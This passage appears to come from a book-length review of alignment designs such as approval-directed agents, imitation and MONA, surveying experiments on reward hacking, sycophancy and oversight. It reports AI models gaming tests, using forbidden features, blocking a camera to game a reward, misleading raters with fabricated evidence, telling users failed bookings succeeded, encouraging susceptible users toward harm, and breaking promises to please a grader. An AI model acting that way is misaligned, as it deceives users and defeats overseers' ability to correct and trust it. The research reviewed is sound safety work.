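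In a podcast interview with David Lindner, a member of the team, Filan (2025) asked why the MONA model didn't learn to write feeble tests as well, since a feeble test can be perfectly correct and so should have earned full marks in the first step. Lindner answered that the model didn't tend to write such tests at the start, and nothing in MONA pushed it toward them. He added that the copy that scored the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this made the copy a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests well but finds ten identical ones odd. The team didn't run the experiment with a scorer that ignored thoroughness completely.

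The same scorer, with the same slight preference, failed to stop the hacking under ordinary training. So the experiment shows that a weak preference can be enough to prevent hacking if no later reward counteracts it. It doesn't show what would happen if the overseer had no preference or slightly preferred the first step of the hack.

In the second setting, the same language model summarised each invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The team constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

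Across five seeds, the MONA models scored close to 0.4. The models with ordinary training scored well above that, which they could do only by using nationality. To confirm this, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The scores of the models with ordinary training fell sharply, while those of the MONA models stayed the same, so nationality had influenced decisions only under ordinary training. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either group.

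The monitor mattered less than the team had expected. In one run they accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already taught it not to mention nationality in such a context. A developer relying on the monitor would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the game as soon as it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points. The experimenters took the approval from the values of a policy that played as intended, sometimes adding random noise to represent a poor overseer.

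Because the game is small, the team could vary how many steps ahead the agents were trained to optimize. The one-step MONA agent didn't block the camera. Agents with longer horizons blocked it more often, though they also coped better with noisy approval. The team repeated the comparison with neural networks, running each method ten times. The MONA agents learned to push in a single box, while agents trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera.

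To test whether MONA avoided the hack only because the agent never came across it, the team started MONA training with a network that already blocked the camera every time. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, at least when the approval is accurate.

Another experiment was inconclusive because no lasting hack emerged for MONA to prevent. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried various ways of colluding, but under both ordinary training and MONA they settled on bidding up to their limits.

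The successful experiments were also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at easy programming problems, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both methods produced well-behaved models. The experiments therefore show what each method does when the model can find a hack, but not how often that would happen in an ordinary project.

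### When approval depends on the outcome

A natural way to improve approval is to check what an action leads to. Farquhar's team tried this in the loan setting. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the original model used it to make the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the model couldn't benefit from coordinating with its own later decisions. The model soon learned to write summaries that let nationality influence the frozen copy.

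The hack returned because the approval now included the later reward. A summary that led to more correct decisions scored higher, and nationality was the best guide to the correct decision. Nobody had to approve of using nationality specifically, because the overseer had approved in advance of whatever raised the score. Ngo said a useful overseer would end up doing this.

*MONA* sets out a range of ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

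| How the overseer arrives at his approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| He imagines finishing the task himself | He rejects plans he couldn't carry out |
| He predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | He rejects good plans he doesn't understand |
| He asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | It may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack produces it |
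| He finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may lead him to complete a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays off |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second method, which the team expects will often be the right one. This method only partly answers Ngo's berry example. The overseer predicts consequences but credits the agent only for those he can see a reason to expect, so he won't approve of buying a mountain if he can't see how it would help with the berries.

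In the interview, Lindner accepted Ngo's claim that a manipulative policy could score best even under MONA, but replied that training is unlikely to find one, because training improves a policy by small changes and each change would have to look good to the overseer at the time. Filan then described a case in which the small changes might look good. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that is mildly toxic and leaves people pleasantly woozy. The overseer foresees that he would give it a thumbs-up after taking it, so he gives it one now. Training then makes the chemicals a little more toxic each time.

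Lindner didn't object to the logic, but thought a person would be more suspicious before taking the chemical than after. If a simulator showed you that you would swallow something and then approve of it, you might well ask why. The overseer in the novel example is less protected, because he can't predict the propaganda in detail without reading it.

Filan pointed out that the danger is greatest when the overseer knows a moderate amount, enough to correctly predict that a plan will score well but not enough to see how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the good score has no reason to favour the plan, and one who sees exactly how the agent will get it can object to the method. Filan's example was an AI that sets up a company and tells it to make a profit. The overseer can predict the profit without knowing that the company will make it by doing something shady. Lindner found it hard to think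 of many such cases for a person who is simply imagining the future, but agreed that a prediction market could produce them.

The company example seems to me more worrying for real systems, because people often delegate work to organisations and programs whose methods they don't understand. An overseer could refuse to approve of delegation, but as Filan said, many ordinary actions set something else to work on a goal.

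### An overseer that learns its judgments

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already played the game as intended. Real overseers would be less reliable. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples.

Heath, an independent researcher, began with the data that Google DeepMind had released from its neural-network runs. In those runs, agents with ordinary training hacked the game 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agents never hacked and played as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures make the original result more precise but don't replicate it, because Heath took them from the published files and didn't retrain the agents.

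His learned overseer was a pair of simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to a game played as intended, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hacked game. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the overseer learned from 512 examples and the agent trained for 1,536 steps. The agent never hacked, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games and failed in almost all the others.

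Heath's agent failed at nearly everything, so it had little opportunity to hack its reward. The original agents trained for about a million steps, some 650 times as long as Heath's. Most of Heath's results also come from a single run of each configuration. With more training, the agent might have learned to play properly or started to block the camera. Heath acknowledges this and presents the study as a pilot.

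Heath's overseer also had direct information about the hack, because it learned from examples of hacked games. MONA is supposed to make such information unnecessary. Even a million training steps with this overseer wouldn't show whether MONA works against hacks that nobody has thought of. A more demanding test would use an overseer that had never seen a blocked camera and had only a rough idea of good play.

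No one seems to have published a test of MONA on a larger language model. According to Lindner, the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations, but the language models of the time were too weak to learn long tasks by reinforcement learning under any method. He expected such tests to be much easier by 2025. In a discussion of its blog post on MONA, the team said that its core members had moved on to other projects and that it hoped others would continue the work on MONA. Much stronger models now learn long tasks by reinforcement learning, so the main obstacle to a realistic test is gone.

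### What MONA leaves unsolved and gives up

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by flattering the overseer. In the programming task, some models wrote code that recognized each of the tests they had written and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar's team argues that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, because a single action offers fewer ways to deceive and has less effect on the world.

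This depends on how much an agent can do in a step. The overseer could let an agent work for a day and then judge the result, or for an hour and then judge whether its approach is sensible. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good solutions. The safe length for a strongly superhuman agent is unknown and might be very short.

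Looking further ahead doesn't always help an agent earn more reward. *MONA* includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a different path and loses 91. A myopic agent could likewise take the first step of a hack by luck, because that step happened to look good. The team considers this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but the possibility prevents them from proving that MONA rules hacks out.

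MONA also doesn't control what an agent wants. An agent might acquire goals of its own during training and choose an action now that commits its later selves to those goals. Reinforcement learning under MONA wouldn't reward that choice, but the approval might not penalize it either if the action looked harmless. The team calls this a reasonable concern and credits it largely to discussions such as Ngo's.

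As in Christiano's design, the agent misses good strategies whose value its overseer can't recognize. *MONA* gives AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of a move the method would make difficult or impossible to learn. Because of this drawback, the team didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually spot and correct reward hacking. They proposed it for later systems whose mistakes people might not notice.

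Move 37 may not be the best example of what would be lost. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that when Lee Sedol returned to the board and saw the move, he thought hard about it rather than dismissing it. Commentators found it strange but seemed to begin to understand it. A strong amateur would probably have rated it poorly, but a top professional might have approved it, and Lindner thought a team of experts might have done so after a debate. Some opening moves that Go programs discovered would be harder to approve, because people saw their value only after about ten more moves.

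Lindner expects an agent trained on approval to become much more capable than its overseer, because judging an idea is often easier than inventing it. He regularly sees research proposals that he recognises as excellent but would never have thought of. Filan suggested measuring the size of this gap by training a Go program with MONA, using the judgments of a second program that plays like a good amateur, and seeing how much stronger the trained program becomes than the second one.

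## What language models trained on human text and human ratings show

Language models provide partial evidence about both designs, because developers train them first to imitate people's writing and then to produce answers that people rate highly. No current model is a pure example of either design. When a model misbehaves, working out which part of its training is responsible takes some care.

### How the training resembles each design

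In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by humans. This is behavioural cloning applied to writing, where the situation is the text so far and the action to copy is the next token. Developers then train the resulting base model to reproduce a smaller set of good answers to users' requests, a further stage of imitation called supervised fine-tuning.

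Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human approval. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the preference model scores highly, usually with a KL limit to keep the language model near its starting point. The preference model serves much the same purpose as Arthur's model of Hugh. Human approval is rarely the only signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed update to ChatGPT, lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company rewards.

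These language models differ greatly from the pure designs. The copycat imitates one person operating the machine by remote control, whereas a base model imitates millions of writers, none of whom was in a chatbot's position. Arthur predicts what Hugh would think of a small action after hours of reflection, whereas raters often judge a whole answer in minutes. Raters also read the answer before judging it, so it can influence its own rating.

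Developers also reward current models for results at the end of long tasks. Neither approval-directed nor imitation-based designs use such rewards, and MONA is meant to avoid them. A fault in a released model could therefore come from the human text, the human ratings or the rewards for results. The most informative studies compare one model at several stages of training, or change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed.

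### What imitation copies along with competence

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat false things that people often write. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

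The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a human participant with internet access answered 94% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. But larger models did better on questions of the same form that didn't involve a misconception, which suggests that they were better at copying people, including their mistakes.

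Lin and colleagues tested many of their questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, so the 58% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-3 was right in ordinary use.

The result also shows a limit on how far an imitator can outperform its teachers. The simulated experts described earlier made different mistakes, so the most common answer was usually right. But when many people share a misconception, choosing the most common answer preserves it.

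Current models do better on these questions. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a GPT model averaged 77 to 80% accuracy across several languages on TruthfulQA and a test of general knowledge. Those figures may not be directly comparable with the 58%, because Lin and colleagues judged full-sentence answers by hand. The GPT model's scores also reflect training other than imitation.

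The same study found that models abandoned some of their correct answers when a user pushed back. The GPT model abandoned 21 to 23% of them. Qwen, a Chinese model, was most accurate in English, scoring 70% on TruthfulQA, but it abandoned 64% of those correct answers. In Japanese, its least accurate language, it abandoned only 10%.

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't sycophancy. Many have attributed it to human ratings, but people also defer to and flatter each other in writing, so a model could have learned the habit by imitation.

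Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared the two explanations using three families of models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In the first of three tests, a user disputed a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, starting with a simple objection and escalating to a citation. In the second, the user described their beliefs and asked which of two positions the model supported. The third measured excessive reassurance in personal advice. The table gives the average score across the three families, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

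| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Reassures too much | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training, which uses comparisons between answers, raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the two imitation stages.

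Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They examined 13 saved models from five families and found that base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, whereas every model with further training did. One possible reason for the conflict is that base models aren't trained to hold conversations, so their scores may depend heavily on how researchers set up the exchange. Both studies found that the habit appears by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

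That doesn't show that the models copied it from people. According to OpenAI's account, existing models write some of the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. If those models had themselves learned from ratings, a new model could learn their flattery by imitating them, and the ratings would still be the original cause.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A model that faithfully copied those people would have endorsed the actions at the same rate, so the excess must come from something else, such as imitating unusually agreeable text or training on ratings.

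### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that sycophancy was widespread among five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

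They then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues fitted the model

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much people favour the feature, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. A weight of 0.24, for instance, turns an even chance into 56%, which is about the largest effect that any single feature had. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

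A further experiment tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the flattering answer 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, although the flattering answers were addressed to someone else.

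Sharma and colleagues also tried something close to Arthur's rule. They had a model instructed to flatter write 4,096 replies to each misconception, then chose the reply that the preference model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge of truth had chosen from the same replies. Selection by the preference model did reduce flattery overall, but far less than better judgment would have. Reinforcement learning also had mixed effects, and some kinds of flattery increased during Claude 2's training.

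More recent data suggest that the bias toward agreement in human ratings is weak and depends on who does the rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 in a collection from five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

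Some cases are more worrying than the averages. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but −2.3 in the five-country collection. Even a weak bias can determine what Arthur does, because if Hugh slightly prefers agreement and two answers are otherwise equal, Arthur will agree every time.

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the problem of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee's team trained a small model with an automated judge, using scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The resulting model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with rules that played those values down. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Across 14 models,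 placing a description of the user just before the request raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without any further training.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Besides flattering people, a model could win undeserved approval by making wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to do this. They distinguished between an answer's correctness, a person's approval of it, and the score that training uses as a substitute for that approval.

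The models had about 7 billion parameters and did two tasks. In one, they chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs. For the question task, Wen's team compared a preference model trained on people's judgments of such arguments with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, after a pilot study showed that their raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

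After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for judging correctly, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
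|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more accurate. On the question task, raters were also more often completely confident in wrong answers. The trained models made more consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence to support them. Their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the raters' tests, which the models had never seen. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but usually failed the first test a rater wrote. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but all of the raters' tests.

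The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters weren't simply making less effort. When Wen's team rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people much less often, which is good evidence that the flawed score caused the problem.

The experiment used small models and raters with little time, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. Arthur, by contrast, would predict Hugh's judgment after much longer thought. But one of the preference models was trained on judgments of arguments by people who had no time limit, and that version misled the later raters about as much as the version trained on public votes. Giving the people who supply the ratings more time is therefore not enough if the preference model doesn't learn what made their judgments careful.

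### Training that finds the susceptible users

Ratings from a chatbot's own users create another problem, because the model's input can contain information about the person giving the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. The users asked about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. After each round, the researchers reinforced the replies with especially good ratings and discouraged those with especially bad ones.

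Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking failed, the user couldn't see the error, and the model got a bad rating if it admitted the failure. It learned instead to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose susceptible users give 1 for encouragement and 0 for good advice, and everyone else does the reverse. The average ratings are

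$$\text{encourage everyone: } 0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.02$$

$$\text{advise everyone well: } 0.02 \times 0 + 0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$$

$$\text{tell them apart: } 0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 1 = 1$$

A model gets the highest average rating by treating susceptible users differently, however small that group is. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users, presumably because the test questions rarely contained the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

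The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only in part. When they mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, test scores improved but the harmful behaviour remained. They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

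The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. It does show that a small minority of such users is enough, at least for models of this size. The researchers found similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

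Something similar seemed to happen in April 2025 to ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

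In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company overruled them because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

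The episode is weaker evidence than Williams's experiment, despite its larger scale, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment. The incident does show that a developer can approve a model after its normal checks, including trials with real users, and reject it within days. OpenAI's explanation is plausible mainly because controlled experiments had already produced similar effects.

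### How much current models flatter, and what it does to people

More than a year later, sycophancy was still common. *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight recent models in longer conversations, found failure rates from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight failed in roughly half or more of the relevant scenarios.

Instructions to stick to the facts reduced flattery but made every model colder. In scenarios where some reassurance was appropriate, failure rates rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra, from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such an instruction is a kind of simple written goal, and it left out part of what users need.

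Results on sycophancy depend heavily on the test. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that 17 models reversed a stance they had taken at rates ranging from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. More capable models generally reversed less often. Keeping to a stance is evidently easier for current models than avoiding every kind of excessive agreement over a long conversation.

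Cheng's team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to study how sycophantic models affect people. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model about a conflict with someone else, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. In the study's 2025 version, participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more, and were more likely to want to use it again. Stanford, where several of the researchers work, reported that participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective (Stanford, 2026).

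An approval-directed agent that learned from these participants would inherit their bias, and more ratings from the same people would only make it more certain of what they like. Ratings from people outside the conflict might help, although the outsiders in the study of misconceptions were sometimes fooled too.

### Do trained models come to seek the score itself?

A model can earn high scores by flattering or cheating without representing the score at all. Reinforcement learning could have taught it habits that happened to score well. If the model instead works out what its grader wants and acts on that, it may behave very differently when it thinks the grader has changed or gone away. A model that did this would resemble the grader-optimisers that Turner expected training not to produce.

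OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to distinguish these possibilities in their o3 study. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers changed those beliefs with the invented documents described earlier.

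Simply telling the model what its grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. The documents, which included thousands of articles, memos and transcripts, presented the preference as a fact. They described only what people or graders wanted and never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

The documents set the grader against another authority because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's preference on the assumption that users shared it. The measure compares the two copies of the model that learned opposite preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other authority, it is

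$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(G_f, D_{\text{not } f}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G_{\text{not } f}, D_f)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. The logit keeps the measure sensitive when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers tested four successive versions of o3 on three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. $\Delta$, averaged over 14 programming tests, rose during training in every comparison that involved the grader. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. So the later versions had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

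The next test concerns honesty instead of style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can't finish its task without breaking the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early version breaks its promise | Late version breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

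By the measure above, $\Delta$ is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version had broken promises at a rate close to the 87% before it saw any of the documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to do this. It mostly stopped breaking promises once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

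To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The measure identified the right authority in most tests, but it often failed for the copy trained to please users. The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had rewarded for passing programming tests until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

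This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pay attention to the grader itself. It comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers had to revise their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results. The evidence doesn't show how strongly the released o3 sought reward.

Individual transcripts are vivid but weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues selected one in which a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Such cheating suggests reward-seeking but doesn't establish it, because it could come from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult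 tests.

### Which of these failures the pure designs would share

A pure imitator would also repeat the falsehoods copied from human text. It would flatter people about as often as its demonstrators do, or more often if its recordings included output from models trained on ratings. Its training would not encourage the misleading arguments in Wen's experiment, because it does not reward convincing answers over typical ones. For the same reason, it would not encourage the imitator to identify susceptible users, although an imitator of confidence tricksters would learn to do so from them.

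An approval-directed agent that learned from actual ratings would share most of the other failures, and myopic training wouldn't prevent them. Wen's models were rewarded for a single answer, so MONA would have trained them in much the same way. Williams's model likewise encouraged susceptible users in a single reply. MONA could help, however, with the conversations about risky decisions. In those, the simulated user acted on the model's advice and then gave better ratings because the experience had been pleasant, and MONA wouldn't count that later rating towards the earlier advice.

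Christiano's original design for Arthur addresses some of these cases. Arthur predicts what Hugh would think if he understood the situation, and if Hugh knew that a booking had failed, he would give a low rating to the claim that it had succeeded. But it is hard to train an agent to predict that judgment when the available ratings come from people who didn't know the booking had failed. Williams's users gave the false claim good ratings, so an agent that learned from those ratings would learn to make it.

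The findings on reward-seeking are harder to apply to Arthur. Højmark's team found that reward-seeking grew in a model that automated graders had rewarded for results, but they didn't test one trained only on people's approval of single steps. Arthur is supposed to follow its overseer's preferences, so sensitivity to those preferences isn't a fault in itself. However, the late version of o3 distinguished between the grader and the people in charge of it, and tended to side with the grader. If Arthur did the same, it would pursue whatever produced its ratings, even when it could tell that Hugh would object.

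## Whether the overseer can keep up with the agent

Arthur, the approval-directed agent, takes an action only if the action looks good to its overseer, Hugh. As Arthur becomes more capable, Hugh has to become a better judge, or Hugh will reject Arthur's best ideas and miss its tricks. Christiano hopes that people can keep up if AI systems help them. Recent experiments give some idea of how well weaker judges supervise stronger models.

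### How much the overseer has to know

Christiano writes in *Abstract approval-direction* that to rate an AI's action well enough, he would need to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more". In his example of the diamond in one of two boxes, suppose the agent, Arthur, has evidence that makes box A 80% likely. If the overseer, Hugh, has the same evidence and thinks about it for at least as long as Arthur, he will also favour box A. But if Hugh lacks the evidence and favours box B, Arthur will predict this and take box B, even though it believes the box is probably empty.

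Hugh can be much slower than Arthur. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano suggests that people need only be "within striking distance" of their AI systems. A person could, for example, take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in a few seconds. People could also use other AI systems to help them, or leave the judging to experts they trust. Christiano meant this arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was when he wrote.

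If designers train Arthur on ratings that Hugh actually gives, Hugh can't spend years on each one. Christiano imagines Hugh spending something like a week on each, working with existing AI systems. He calls it a big open question whether Hugh would then be well enough informed.

Hugh has to find out everything Arthur knows about how good an action is, a difficulty researchers call informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why Hugh may fail at this even if he is more intelligent than Arthur. Suppose Hugh wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them. Arthur knows whether it hid a message, but Hugh can't tell. He has to rate pictures with and without messages the same, so training gives Arthur no reason to leave the messages out.

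Some flaws of this kind are easier to deal with. If Arthur fills in part of a Sudoku grid, Hugh may be unable to tell whether the numbers belong to a full solution, because he may have found a different one himself. Arthur can prove that they do by showing him the rest. But if Arthur produces a cat picture with no hidden message, it has no short proof that the message is absent. Only the presence of a message can be proved easily, by someone who knows how to decode it. Hugh therefore needs a way to hear the arguments against an action, and Arthur has little reason to supply them.

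Hugh could give a low rating to anything he doesn't understand. Christiano described the drawback of this policy in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Christiano thinks many useful actions may work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover. A developer who refused to use them might fall behind a less careful one.

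### Amplification

Christiano's proposed solution is amplification, in which each version of the AI helps people train the next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses $\text{Amp}(M)$ to denote a person answering questions with the help of a model $M$.

Imagine that somebody asks whether a town should replace an old bridge. A person splits this into ten smaller questions, such as how much traffic the bridge carries and how fast its steel is rusting. Copies of the model answer them, and the person weighs the answers and writes a conclusion. The developers collect many questions and conclusions of this kind, then train a new model to go straight from the question to the conclusion. In the next round the new model is the helper, so each of the ten smaller questions gets the treatment that the whole bridge question got before. In symbols,

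$$M_{k+1} \approx \text{Amp}(M_k)$$

If $M_0$ answers like one person working alone, $M_1$ does the work of 11 people, $M_2$ of 111 and $M_4$ of 11,111. With perfect training and endless rounds, the model would approach an enormous tree of people who consult each other, which Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH").

Hubinger distinguishes two ways to train the new model. In imitative amplification, it learns to give the same answer as the person with helpers. In approval-based amplification, it proposes its own answer, the person with helpers rates that answer, and training favours highly rated answers.

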